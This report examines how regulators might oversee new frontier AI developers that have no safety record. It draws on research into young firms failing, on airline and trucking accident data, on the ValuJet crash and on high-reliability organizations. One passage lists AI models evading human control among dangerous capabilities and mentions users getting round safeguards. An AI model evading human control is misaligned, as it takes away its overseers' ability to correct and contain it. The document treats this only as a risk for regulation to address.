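# How regulators should treat new frontier AI developers with no safety track record

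## Who are the new entrants, and what is missing when they have no track record?

A frontier developer is an organization that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest general capability of the day. Examples include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Such a model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. Training is the long computation that sets these numbers, using very large amounts of text, images and other data. The resulting model is general-purpose, so it can write software, read contracts and help with chemistry.

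That breadth is also why governments worry. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, a summary of a longer white paper, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager define frontier models as those whose capabilities could severely threaten public safety. Their examples of dangerous capabilities include designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software and evading human control. They doubt that self-regulation by companies will protect the public sufficiently.

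The alternative is an oversight regime, a set of rules, bodies and powers that outsiders use to supervise developers. Anderljung and colleagues outline one in which experts and other interested parties write safety standards and keep revising them. Developers disclose enough for a regulator to see what they are building, and whistleblowers get legal protection. A government authority may then make the standards binding and punish developers who break them.

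A new entrant is an organization that is building or releasing frontier models for the first time, whether it is a start-up or an established company moving in from another business. Regulators can review several years of releases, incidents and promises from OpenAI or Anthropic, but a new entrant has little or no such record. It may join the leading developers with its first release, before any outsider has seen how it behaves. Regulators have to decide what to ask of such a company, and when.

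### Four kinds of newcomer

Many start-ups could become frontier developers. Radical Ventures, an investor, defines a "NeoLab" in *the rise of the neolab* as a start-up that pursues long-term technical breakthroughs, typically under researchers who have left a leading company or university. It counts more than 40 of them, with $40 billion raised over three years. Leonis Capital, another investor, counts 119, with $94.3 billion raised since 2024, according to 新浪科技's *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), a Chinese article on how investors price these companies. Most of the 119 have no revenue. Leonis includes robotics and AI for science, so its total does not predict how many frontier developers there will be.

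Regulators probably know least about start-ups founded by people new to the field. The nearest current example is Arcee AI, a little-known Silicon Valley company that in late 2025 spent most of its remaining cash on one open-weight model, whose parameters anyone may download and modify. Its chief executive told the Wall Street Journal that nearly every leading venture capital firm had turned Arcee down, as 凤凰网科技 (2026) relays in Chinese in *美媒揭美国AI最尴尬一幕*. The model has 400 billion parameters and cost about $20 million to build, and investors now value the company at more than $1 billion, as Dina (2026) reports in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*. Arcee is an imperfect example, because nobody trains a model of that size without knowing machine learning well. But Anderljung and colleagues expected the computing for a frontier model to cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more,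 so that regulation would affect only a handful of rich companies. Arcee's model is not at the frontier, but if large models keep getting cheaper, regulation will have to cover more companies.

Veterans of leading labs start companies too, and they raise far more. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it released any product. In July 2026 it released Inkling, the first model it trained from scratch. The company concedes in its announcement, *Inkling* (2026), that stronger models exist.

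Safe Superintelligence is a more extreme case. Ilya Sutskever founded it with two colleagues in June 2024, a month after leaving OpenAI. Over the next two years it published no research and sold nothing, yet investors valued it at $32 billion in 2025, according to 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), a Chinese report on rumours of its first model. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reports that by late August 2026 it had raised $7 billion and still had not shown the public a product. An overseer will have no earlier, weaker release to compare with its first one.

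A large company new to the frontier has a long history, but it may tell regulators little about the safety of its frontier models. Meta, the owner of Facebook, released a model called Muse Wonder in October 2026 and claimed that it matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and on financial and legal work. Constantin (2026) notes in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta published no benchmark results (scores on standard tests) to support the claim, and that it was the company's third such claim of the year. Meta has released AI models for years, however, and by its own figures an earlier model came fourth on one index in April, with 52 points against 57 for the leaders. A regulator therefore has plenty of material on Meta, but much of it concerns social networks and less capable models.

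Some new developers are outside the regulator's reach. Lin Junyang led work on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open-weight models, until he left in March 2026. In May he registered a company in Shanghai, Yuyong Technology (语用科技), and by August investors valued it at about $2 billion with no product and no revenue, according to 虎嗅's *离开大厂的第一百天，他们成了独角兽* (2026), a Chinese survey of such start-ups. An American or European regulator has little power over a company like this until it sells something in their markets, but its models could reach users there anyway. 凤凰网科技 describes many companies switching to Chinese open-weight models over the past year because they cost less. On OpenRouter, a platform that tracks which models people use, Chinese models overtook American ones in total use this year, 董 reports in *前OpenAI CTO的首款AI大模型*. Thinking Machines based Inkling's architecture on one Chinese model,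 DeepSeek-V3, and refined Inkling with data generated by another, Kimi K2.5. An American entrant can therefore build on the work of developers whom no American regulator supervises.

The four kinds of entrant overlap. Lin is as much a veteran as Murati, and for regulators in Beijing, Murati's company is the one out of reach.

### What an overseer learns from a track record

A track record is the observable history of an organization's conduct and outcomes, including its incidents, disclosures, test results, and kept and broken promises. It matters partly because nobody can reliably determine whether a model is safe by examining it. Anderljung and colleagues point out that developers cannot dependably predict what a new model will be able to do, that researchers regularly discover further abilities by adapting a model or giving it tools, and that users find ways around developers' safeguards.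 Safety therefore depends heavily on how hard the people in charge look for danger and what they do when they find it. An overseer normally uses the track record to judge those people's competence, candour and willingness to give up profit for safety.

Competence is the easiest to show without a history. An entrant can let outsiders test its model and inspect its procedures, and can name the staff who will run its safety work. 箫 (2026) reports in *OpenAI前女CTO创业发布首款AI模型* that Thinking Machines says it tested whether its model Inkling might help someone make a biological weapon or mount a cyberattack, and that the model did well. The same result from an independent tester would carry more weight. Even then, evidence about one model wouldn't show whether the company could catch a problem in its next one or cope with an emergency after release.

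Candour is harder to demonstrate, because it is easy to be honest until there is bad news to report. Thinking Machines did volunteer that it was still working out how to adjust Inkling's safeguards, given that anyone can alter an open-weight model. This is some evidence of candour, though perhaps not much, since critics had already raised the same worry about open-weight models in general. An entrant can make concealment difficult by publishing its test results in full, letting inspectors in and protecting employees who talk to the regulator, which leaves the regulator with less to take on trust.

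A company can hardly show in advance that it will give up profit for safety. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, reported that OpenAI called off the model's October 2026 launch after it failed safety tests. One such decision does not settle OpenAI's character, but regulators can use it as evidence. A start-up with nothing to sell has never faced that choice. Its founders can state their intentions, as those of Safe Superintelligence did when they said they would advance capability and safety together and stay out of the race for frequent releases. An entrant might also make its promises expensive to break, for instance by putting up money that it would forfeit. But its finances may well make those promises harder to keep. A company that has put most of its cash into a single model, as Arcee did, would find it hard to shelve that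 model over a worrying test.

Investors also have no track record to judge, so they rely on the founders' careers. 虎嗅 counts at least nine AI companies that reached a valuation of $1 billion within six months of their founding, nearly all without a product or revenue, and concludes that investors were buying the founder's CV. A CV may be a reasonable basis for betting on a technical breakthrough, but it gives a safety regulator little evidence. It can show that a person built strong models inside a large organization, but that organization's safety staff and procedures stayed behind when the founder left.

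Leonis compares the new AI labs with biotechnology companies, whose investors also pay for years of research before any sales. In biotechnology, each stage of clinical testing has defined measures of success, which give outsiders fixed points at which to revise their opinion. The new AI labs offer only scattered signals of progress, according to 新浪科技's account of Leonis's view. Leonis was discussing prices, but an overseer judging safety also lacks fixed points at which to reassess a lab.

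### Thresholds, licences and staged deployment

Proposals for AI mostly draw on three tools. One is a threshold, a measurable line above which duties apply. It may be based on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model) or on the developer's annual revenue. The choice matters for start-ups because they can train a very large model, and so cross a compute threshold, before they earn anything.

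Licensing requires a company to get permission before it acts, and it takes two forms. An organizational licence, such as a bank's charter, allows a company to carry on an activity, and the regulator grants it after examining the company's people, procedures and resources. Product approval, such as a drug regulator's clearance of a new medicine, allows a company to sell or release one product, based on evidence about that product. Anderljung and colleagues raise the possibility of licensing "the deployment and potentially the development" of frontier models, which could cover both forms. An entrant with a thoroughly tested model but no emergency plan might deserve product approval without deserving an organizational licence.

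Staged deployment means releasing a model to progressively more users or for more uses, with conditions for each step. At the US government's request, OpenAI first gave GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", to allow time for assessments of what the model could do. It released the model to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). In September, it began a phased release of GPT-6 Astra (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). OpenAI was already an established developer, but staged deployment is also attractive for a newcomer because each step gives it some of the track record it lacks.

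Whichever tool a regulator picks, lenient entry rules expose the public to untested organizations, while strict ones shield existing companies from competition and may keep out a safer competitor. In the extreme case, where a company needs a clean record before it may release a model and can build a record only by releasing models, no new company will ever qualify. Anderljung and colleagues weigh the danger of stifling innovation against the danger of moving too slowly, and they list regulatory capture, in which an industry bends its regulator to its own interests, among the questions they cannot yet answer. They also disclose that employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft helped to write the white paper, and they call the suspicion this arouses healthy.

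### Two meanings of failure

Much of the research on why new organizations fail measures only whether they go out of business, because closures are easy to date and count. The results may not apply to failures that cause harm. If Arcee's gamble had failed in 2025, its investors would have lost their money, but the public would have lost very little. A company can also cause serious harm and keep growing.

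Business failure still affects safety in at least two ways. A developer running out of money has a reason to cut testing short and release early. A developer that closes can no longer monitor its released models, or repeat the risk assessment and update the safeguards when someone discovers a new capability, as Anderljung and colleagues recommend. If it ran its model on its own servers, the model will probably go offline, but if it published the weights, copies will stay in use with no developer to maintain them.

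## Do new organizations fail more often, and are they less safe?

In 1965 the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe proposed that new organizations generally fail more often than old ones. He called this the liability of newness and gave four causes. People in a new organization have to learn roles that nobody there has filled before. A safety manager who joins an old company can copy what the last one did, but one who joins a start-up may find that nobody has decided what the job includes. The organization also has to invent routines for doing and checking work. Until it has them, staff deal with each problem as it comes up, which takes longer and leads to mistakes. Many of the staff are strangers to one another and don't yet know whose judgement to trust. A new organization also lacks the ties to customers, suppliers and other outsiders that its older competitors have.

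Stinchcombe was writing about survival, but his argument also gives some reason to expect new organizations to be less safe. Confusion about who checks what could cause an accident as well as close a company, although a shortage of regular customers can close one without endangering anyone.

Michael Hannan and John Freeman, also sociologists, turned the idea into a theory of selection in 1984. They argued that customers, investors and courts favour organizations that perform reliably and can show afterwards how they reached a decision and what they spent. To do either, an organization has to keep its structure stable from day to day, through roles and routines that outlast the people in them. These take time to build, so organizations should fail less often as they age. The same stability makes old organizations slow to change, and Hannan and Freeman thought that a major reorganization could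 raise the risk of failure again. On this view, a company like Meta brings its money and name to frontier AI, but a newly assembled frontier team may still lack routines. "Reliable" here means consistent, and a consistent organization can still be unsafe, as when a factory makes the same dangerous product every day.

### When new organizations close

Researchers measure the risk of closing at each age with the hazard rate. If T is the age at which an organization closes, the hazard at age t is

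h(t) = lim (Δt → 0) P(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt = f(t) / S(t)

where f(t) is the probability density of closing at age t and S(t) is the probability of surviving that long. With age in months, a hazard of 0.03 means that about 3 in every 100 organizations still alive at the start of a month close during it. If Stinchcombe was right, the hazard is highest at the very beginning and falls from there.

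The most careful test is Yang and Aldrich (2017), *"The liability of newness" revisited*. It used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people who were just starting a business, then interviewed them every year until 2011. Among the 1,030 ventures analysed, the monthly hazard of closure fell steadily from about 0.031 at the start to 0.015 by month 40. About half of the ventures closed during the study.

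Most earlier researchers used business registries, which miss the earliest failures. A founder who gives up in the fourth month, before registering, never appears in a registry. Only about half of the ventures in Yang and Aldrich's sample registered with a government agency. Registry data therefore over-represent the hardier ventures. Surveys of founders have a milder form of the same problem, as Yang and Aldrich (2012) pointed out, because some time always passes between the start of a venture and the first interview. In their later study, they corrected for this by counting a venture as at risk of failure only from the month it entered the survey.

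The missing deaths may explain why some researchers found a different pattern, known as the liability of adolescence. Josef Brüderl and Rudolf Schüssler (1990) studied firms on the register of Munich's Chamber of Commerce and found that the hazard rose at first, peaked at 0.018 a month and then fell. Mark Fichman and Daniel Levinthal (1991) argued that starting money and goodwill carry a new organization through a honeymoon period, however badly it performs, and that closures follow when they run out. New banks tend to follow a similar course. Yang and Aldrich found no early peak in their data. Their highest hazard, which they give as 0.031 in one place and 0.026 in another, is well above Munich's. They conclude that the registry studies started too late to cover the worst months.

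AI companies could still follow an adolescent pattern. The median venture in the American sample received about $700 in its first year, which allows hardly any honeymoon, and more than half of the ventures had a single owner. Yang and Aldrich warn that most were low-technology and poorly funded. Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $7 billion, could probably survive years of poor management, so a regulator can infer very little from its survival so far about how well it works.

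Gaël Le Mens, Michael Hannan and László Pólos reviewed the evidence on age and failure in 2011 and found it mixed. In some studies the failure rate falls from founding onward, in others it peaks early, and in others it rises again when organizations are old. They argued that the pattern depends on what an organization starts with and how it learns afterwards. A regulator therefore can't assume that a failure curve from one industry fits another.

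### Learning or weeding out

Even a falling hazard does not prove that organizations improve with age, because the weak ones may just close sooner. Suppose 500 weak ventures close at 5% a month and 500 strong ones at 1%, and none of them gets better or worse. The average hazard starts at 3%. After 40 months, about 64 weak ventures and 334 strong ones remain, and the average has dropped to 1.6%, close to what Yang and Aldrich observed.

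If new companies learn, it makes sense for a regulator to supervise them closely while they do, but if the weak ones merely drop out, the regulator would do better to identify them before they start.

Yang and Aldrich's other results at least partly favour learning. They estimated how much each characteristic of a venture raised or lowered its hazard. Little of what founders brought with them helped, though five years of experience in the same industry cut the hazard by 10% and ten years cut it by 20%. Management experience, previous start-ups and earlier work with co-founders made no detectable difference. Money invested in the first year helped, but the effect disappeared once Yang and Aldrich accounted for later investment.

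What founders did after starting mattered more. The hazard of failure was 26% lower for founders who prepared a business plan, 30% lower for those who retained a lawyer, 32% lower for those who retained an accountant, 38% lower for those who joined a trade association and 46% lower for those who signed an ownership agreement. These differences largely held after Yang and Aldrich controlled for revenue and cash flow. Some of this is surely reverse causation, since a founder who is about to give up doesn't hire a lawyer. But the results fit Stinchcombe's view that an organization survives by building routines and outside ties.

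These figures give only modest support to investors who value an AI start-up by its founder's CV. Industry experience helped, but ten years of it lowered the risk of failure by less than retaining an accountant did. The finding on co-founders is weaker than it looks, because only 8% of the ventures had owners who had worked together before. We can infer little from it about a research team that leaves a leading lab as a group.

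### New airlines

To find out whether new organizations also have more accidents, researchers need accident counts for many new firms and a measure of the firms' activity, so they can calculate accident rates. A new rocket's first launches fail unusually often, but there are few of them. There is much more data on American airlines and trucking companies.

The United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, and many new ones started. *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, compares established airlines with 79 that had five or fewer years of experience. It uses every accident, incident and enforcement action on record from 1990 to 1994. The new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, and the established ones had 0.36. An accident involves a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. Incidents are less serious events,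 such as engine malfunctions. Enforcement actions are the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA's) responses to suspected violations, from warning letters to the loss of a licence. "Large" airlines in the table are those flying aircraft with more than 30 seats or an equivalent payload.

| Per 100,000 departures | New large | Established large | New commuter | Established commuter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
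| Accidents | 1.35 | 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Incidents | 11.5 | 5.1 | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Enforcement actions | 64.3 | 7.8 | 7.0 | 6.2 |

The accident figures rest on very few events. New airlines had 13 accidents in the five years, compared with about eight if they had matched the established airlines' rate. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide roughly one time in 20. Nearly all of the difference comes from the new large airlines, whose rate of 1.35 amounts to four accidents at three companies. The other 26 had none. The Department of Transportation objected to the small numbers, and GAO replied that it had counted every event rather than taking a sample. That is a fair defence of the figures as a record of those five years, but it doesn't show whether the next five would have looked the same.

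Incidents are more numerous, with 176 at new airlines, so the result is firmer. The new airlines' incident rate was 52% higher than that of established airlines. New commuter airlines began with about the same rate as established ones, reached twice that rate in their third year and then improved. At new large airlines, the rate more than tripled between the first year and the second. These later rises are closer to the adolescent pattern than to Stinchcombe's.

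One possible reason is that airlines have to pass an examination before they fly. The Department of Transportation assesses a new airline's managers, finances and willingness to follow the rules, while the FAA checks its manuals, aircraft, facilities and staff. The airline may match its approved plan most closely on its first day, and less so as it hires, buys aircraft and adds routes.

Safety records also varied widely around these averages. More than half of the new airlines had no incidents, though some of them flew very little. Ten new large airlines received 74% of the enforcement actions against their group, and ten commuter airlines received 82% of those against theirs. A regulator who treated every new airline as dangerous would have been wrong about many of them.

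### The ValuJet crash

ValuJet shows that a regulator can have warning signs and still act too slowly. The airline began flying in October 1993 with two aircraft and had 47 about two years later. In October 1994, FAA inspectors found 35 violations. The two most serious were flying with broken cargo door locks and making more than 140 flights with a leaking hydraulic line, for which the FAA fined the company $8,500. ValuJet's incident rate through 1994 was 40% above the average for new large airlines, yet the GAO found that the FAA had inspected it only about a third as often as that group.

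Inspectors found another 58 violations in September 1995. The FAA began a special scrutiny programme for ValuJet in February 1996, and a preliminary report on 6 May listed 130 findings. Five days later a ValuJet aircraft crashed in Florida, killing all 110 people on board. The airline agreed in June to stop flying and resumed at the end of September with a much smaller fleet.

The National Transportation Safety Board traced the ValuJet crash to a fire in the cargo hold. A maintenance contractor had packed unspent oxygen generators without safety caps and mislabelled them. The Board also blamed ValuJet for failing to supervise the contractor, and the FAA for not requiring smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold. ValuJet's poor supervision is consistent with a young company outgrowing its controls, but the missing equipment had nothing to do with the airline's age, since established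 airlines flew planes with the same kind of hold.

The changes that followed addressed both problems. Regulators banned such generators as cargo on passenger aircraft, and in 1998 the FAA required fire detection and suppression systems in the cargo holds of both old and new airlines. For new airlines, an internal FAA review in September 1996 recommended closer surveillance for at least the first five years, with periodic reviews of management, finances and operations. Until then, FAA guidelines had not called for extra attention to new airlines. The reform took a while to work, and GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1999) describes the FAA's new inspection system as promising but still in need of repair.

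### New trucking companies

Trucking has far more new firms, and in the 1990s it had almost no barrier to entry. A company could start hauling goods between states once it had registered and bought insurance, according to *New Entrant Safety Research*, a 1999 summary by the Federal Highway Administration. Thomas Corsi and Philip Fanara reported in 1988 that trucking firms with up to about three years' experience had significantly higher crash rates and lower compliance with safety rules than older firms. They called the improvement with age a safety learning curve.

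When federal researchers repeated the work with more data and Corsi's help, the link between a firm's age and its crash rate largely disappeared. The Volpe Center's *New Entrant Safety Research* (1998) drew on 23,575 government reviews of trucking firms. Firms one to three years old had 0.758 crashes per million miles, and firms more than eight years old had 0.673, but firms five to six years old had the highest rate, 0.818. In a second analysis, of crashes per vehicle in 1996, the newest firms had a slightly lower rate than the oldest. The newest firms had clearly more crashes than the oldest only among those that carried other people's goods for hire, and even there the rate did not fall smoothly with age.

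New and older firms differed far more in compliance than in crashes. FHWA reports 128.8 serious safety-management violations per 1,000 drivers for firms in their first year and 3.3 for firms more than eight years old. That ratio of nearly 40 to 1 is hard to reconcile with a difference in crashes of about 13%.

Part of the explanation may be that the rate is calculated per driver, while a management failure can occur once per company, however many drivers it has. One such failure counts as 500 per 1,000 drivers at a firm with two drivers, but as 10 at a firm with 100. New firms are mostly tiny, so the measure makes them look worse than they are. The crash comparison probably understates any real difference, because it counted experienced firms as new. The Volpe Center dated each firm from its federal registration, then discovered that many had been operating for some time before they registered.

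Two years later the Volpe Center tried again, using a scoring system that ranks firms on several kinds of safety data. Wright (2000), in *Analysis of New Entrant Motor Carrier Safety Performance and Compliance Using SafeStat*, found that 47.7% of firms less than two years old fell into the worst band for crashes, against 23.7% of experienced firms. But the system scored only firms with at least two crashes, so the comparison leaves out the many new firms with one crash or none. A new firm with one truck and two crashes is bound to have a terrible rate. The figure therefore shows that the worst new firms have very high crash rates, but it doesn't show that new firms are usually unsafe.

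Later work has not removed the doubt. *The impact of new entrants and the new entrant program* (Cantor, Corsi and Grimm, 2017) found significantly better safety performance among firms that had entered before the government began its programme for newcomers. Those firms were also older, so it is hard to say how much of the difference the programme explains. *New Entrant Analysis* (Burrill, 2023) presented registration and crash data from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which now regulates trucking. Firms that entered in 2018 were involved in about 1.3% of all large truck and bus crashes that year and about 3.5% by 2021, according to FreightWaves' *FMCSA data shows rise in crash rates among new-entrant carriers*. These figures are shares of all crashes, not crash rates, as the headline says, so they would rise if the firms drove more miles. The 2018 figure also covers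 only part of a year for any firm that started partway through it.

Congress ordered more oversight of new trucking firms before it was clear whether they crashed more often. FMCSA's *New Entrant Safety Assurance Process* (2008) explains that Congress acted because studies showed that new firms broke basic safety-management rules much more often and received less supervision. A new firm now spends 18 months under monitoring, with a safety audit and roadside inspections, according to FMCSA's *New Entrant Brochure*.

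Lockridge (2026), in *New Entrants, Chameleon Carriers, and Safety*, reports that more than 100,000 trucking companies enter each year, about twice as many as regulators can audit, and that FMCSA completes barely half of the audits on time. In 2012 Congress told the Department of Transportation to introduce an entry exam, but FMCSA has never done so. Lockridge also describes "chameleon carriers", firms that shut down after safety violations and reopen under another name, sometimes a relative's. Chameleon carriers make new firms look more dangerous than real beginners are. They also show that if a regulator attaches a track record to a company and not to the people who run it, the worst operators can erase their records by starting a new company.

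### Inspection, size, money and growth

New companies could look worse just because regulators inspect them more closely and so find more problems. The FAA inspected new large airlines about three times as often per departure as established ones. But it took enforcement action against them eight times as often, or about two and a half times as often per inspection. Commuter airlines are a better comparison because the FAA inspected new and established ones about equally often, and the new ones still had 31% more incidents per departure. In trucking, the bias favors new firms because they are reviewed less often. Wright estimates that about 1.2% of new firms received a full government review over two years, compared with 3.4% of experienced ones.

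Firm size is a more serious rival explanation. Most new trucking firms have only one or two trucks, and the National Academies cite substantial evidence that larger firms comply better with safety rules. Some of what looks like the effect of inexperience must therefore be the effect of small size, and simple comparisons of old and new firms cannot separate the two. *An Exploratory Investigation of New Entrant Motor Carriers' Longitudinal Safety Performance* (Miller and Saldanha, 2018) improves on those comparisons by following a large sample of new firms over time. It found support for two distinct paths among them, and a firm's size affected its path. Regulators would therefore likely be wrong to assume that every new company will improve at the same pace.

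Where a company comes from can matter more than its age. Wright also compared American, Canadian and Mexican trucking firms on roadside vehicle inspections, and a firm's country predicted the condition of its trucks far better than its age did. Among Mexican firms, 58.7% of new entrants and 58.9% of experienced firms fell into the worst band, compared with 8.6% and 7.0% among Canadian firms.

Thin finances and fast growth are harder to separate from newness as explanations, because new companies often have both. In 1986 GAO listed traits that the FAA had noticed in many of the airlines it picked for in-depth inspection, including heavy use of contractors for maintenance and training, rapid expansion, and financial or labour trouble. ValuJet had at least the first two. The list doesn't show how many safe airlines had the same traits, so it is more useful for choosing which airlines to inspect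 than for judging whether they are unsafe.

FAA officials told GAO that new airlines may have more incidents because their fleets grow faster than they can train staff and maintain aircraft. This was a guess, but it would explain why incidents peaked in the second or third year rather than the first. Trucking research is little help in testing it. *Effects of Motor Carriers' Growth or Contraction on Safety* notes that most researchers have studied fixed traits such as size, age and financial performance, and have studied change much less. If growth is the cause, age is only a rough proxy for it, and regulators should also watch old companies that suddenly expand. Among AI developers, that would include a large technology company that builds a frontier team in a few months.

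### How far evidence about closure applies to safety

The causes of business failure seem to carry over to safety better than the failure rates do. Unfamiliar roles and missing routines could plausibly produce both closures and accidents, and the poor compliance of new airlines and trucking firms suggests that they do. Some direct evidence of a link comes from FMCSA, which reports that small new trucking firms that completed a course of safety training and testing between 2010 and 2012 failed fewer audits, had fewer violations and crashes, and were more likely to stay in business. Firms that finish such a course may be more careful to begin with, so the training probably explains only part of the difference.

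Age has a much smaller effect on accidents than on closures, however. In Yang and Aldrich's sample, the risk of closing halved in 40 months. In the Volpe Center's main analysis, trucking firms more than eight years old had only 11% fewer crashes per mile than firms one to three years old. A regulator who used closure rates to estimate accident rates would greatly overestimate the danger of newcomers.

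New firms that close early can do less harm than those that survive and grow. A trucking firm that folds in its third month has driven few miles and probably hurt nobody, whereas ValuJet had expanded rapidly for two years before its fatal crash. The AI start-ups that succeed fastest may likewise deserve the closest watch, because their models reach the most people before the companies have developed reliable routines.

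Experience may also matter less in frontier AI than in transport. An airline repeats much the same flight thousands of times, and its staff can learn from each small fault. A frontier developer releases few models, and each may have abilities that the last one lacked. New developers would therefore learn more slowly, but established ones would also have less of an advantage.

Monitoring periods also need some adjustment. Eighteen months is a reasonable time to monitor a trucking firm that starts driving soon after it registers. But Safe Superintelligence went more than two years without a public product, so an 18-month period starting at its founding would have ended before its first release. A period that starts at the first release, and restarts or lengthens when use grows sharply, would fit the airline evidence better.

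## How does an organization become reliable, and can a new one do it quickly?

If missing routines cause accidents as well as closures, a regulator needs to know which routines matter for safety and how long they take to build. The main evidence comes from research on high-reliability organizations, which run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s a group at Berkeley studied three of them: air traffic control, a Californian electricity grid and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers.

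Aircraft carriers are the most useful case for judging new organizations, because most people on board are always fairly new. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that nearly the whole crew changes about every 40 months and that half the officers leave each year. These crews still land jets on a short, moving deck 8,000 to 10,000 times in a typical deployment, and serious errors are rare. Beginners can evidently run a dangerous operation reliably if they join one that already works.

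### Four practices and why they take time

Aircraft carriers rely heavily on redundancy, so that a second person or device can catch an error or take over a failed task. When a jet lands, a hook on its tail catches a cable, and engines below deck control how hard the cable pulls. Crews set each engine by hand for the aircraft's weight. If they set it too high, the hook can tear out, and if too low, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck. As the crews call out the settings, up to a dozen people listen and react to anything that sounds wrong. By April 1987, the USS Enterprise had handled 250,000 landings, which required about a million separate settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error.

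Redundancy works well only if the checks fail independently. Suppose each of two checks misses one fault in 100. If the misses are unrelated, both checks miss the same fault about once in 10,000. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as an error in the manual, both miss it about 11 times in 10,000. The space shuttle Challenger had a backup for the seal that failed in 1986, but the main seal's failure led the backup to fail too. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) adds that the backup made managers overconfident about launching in cold weather. An AI developer has a similar problem if its two safety tests come from the same team and the same list of dangers. A useful checker has to know the job well without sharing the blind spots of the person doing it, and a new company may have few such people.

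Reliable organizations also report near misses, so that they can fix a cause before it does harm. *Managing the Unexpected*, by Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, describes a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson who reported losing a tool on deck. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the ship sent its airborne planes to land bases until the crew found it. The next day, officers commended the sailor at a ceremony. A new company can write a rule against punishing such reports on its first day, but staff will probably believe it only after they have seen someone admit an expensive mistake and keep their job.

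Even aircraft carriers lose some information about near misses. Rochlin and colleagues note that crews do not record a wrong cable setting if someone corrects it in time, so the Navy cannot count these cases. Weick and Sutcliffe want staff to assume that something is always going wrong unnoticed, an attitude they call preoccupation with failure. *Organizing for Reliable Work*, a summary of their ideas from Finland's transport agency, Traficom, acknowledges that this attitude is hard to sustain.

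Deference to expertise means that in a crisis the decision passes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank. On an aircraft carrier, even the most junior sailor on deck must halt flights if they see a danger, without asking permission. Superiors may criticize the decision later, but they don't punish the sailor for a mistake, and they often praise good decisions in public. In calmer times the crew goes back to following formal ranks. For this to work, juniors have to be right fairly often and seniors have to trust them, which is unlikely while the staff are still the strangers Stinchcombe described.

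The habit can also break down quickly. In 2001 the submarine USS Greeneville surfaced into a Japanese fishing vessel and killed nine people. The sonar operator and another technician had not questioned the captain's actions, though their jobs required it. According to APSF (2003), the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation, the submarine's culture went from high to low reliability within hours. Hospitals that adopt these practices find deference to expertise hard to establish at all. In *Striving for high reliability in healthcare*, staff at a hospital with a reliability programme could give few examples of changes in who made decisions.

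The fourth practice is constant training. Before each deployment, a carrier's crew goes through a "workup", spending many weeks handling single aircraft and then many more handling growing numbers of them. Rochlin and colleagues followed one carrier whose workup the Navy had cut by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a difficult exercise, at visibly higher risk. Manuals can't replace this training, because they mostly record past errors and contain little about how to make the whole ship work.

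New ships show the value of experience. The first crew of one new carrier could not arrange aircraft on the deck effectively, partly because the builders had laid out the planning model at right angles to the deck. But that crew belonged to a navy with decades of carrier experience, and its veteran petty officers and many of its officers had served on similar ships. The Soviet Navy had no such people when it was fitting out its first large carrier in 1987. Rochlin and colleagues predicted that it would need several workups of two or three years each to approach Western performance, and that people would probably die. The ship, later named Admiral Kuznetsov, lost two jets within a month off Syria in 2016, both after trouble with its landing cables. The forecast was hardly too pessimistic, although the Russian navy's long shortage of money may explain the losses as well as inexperience does.

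An AI start-up's position is closer to the Soviets' than to a new American ship's. It may hire a few veterans, but it has no larger organization to supply tested procedures and trained people.

### Perrow, Sagan and the part played by luck

After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. In these technologies, parts affect one another in ways nobody planned or can easily see (interactive complexity), and faults spread faster than people can respond (tight coupling). Operators need freedom to improvise because the system is complex, but they also need to follow a central plan instantly because faults spread so fast. Perrow thought that no organization could manage both. Adding safety devices might make things worse, since each one makes the system more complex.

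Aircraft carriers seem to refute Perrow, because their crews switch between strict hierarchy and local judgement as the situation requires. But Leveson and colleagues argue that carriers and air traffic control were poor test cases, because neither is tightly coupled. Controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time for correcting a mistake. Carriers in peacetime, which is when the Berkeley group was on board, can delay a landing or send the plane elsewhere. Leveson and colleagues also criticize Perrow for classing commercial aircraft as riskier than mining, when the accident records show the opposite. In their view, risk depends on how engineers design a particular system, so an industry as a whole has no fixed level of risk.

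This is encouraging for newcomers, because a company can design slack into its operations before it has any experience. For an AI developer, that means keeping the ability to restrict or withdraw a model, which the developer loses if it publishes the weights. Complexity is harder to reduce by design, because new models are so unpredictable.

Scott Sagan's *The limits of safety* (1993) examined what looked like the best safety record of all, since no nuclear weapon has ever gone off by accident. In formerly classified archives, Sagan found that lost American bombers carrying nuclear weapons had flown into the Soviet warning network, and that Air Force officers had tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders. A passage quoted in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* attributes such problems to "the inherent limits of organizational safety", and Sagan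 did not blame them on incompetence.

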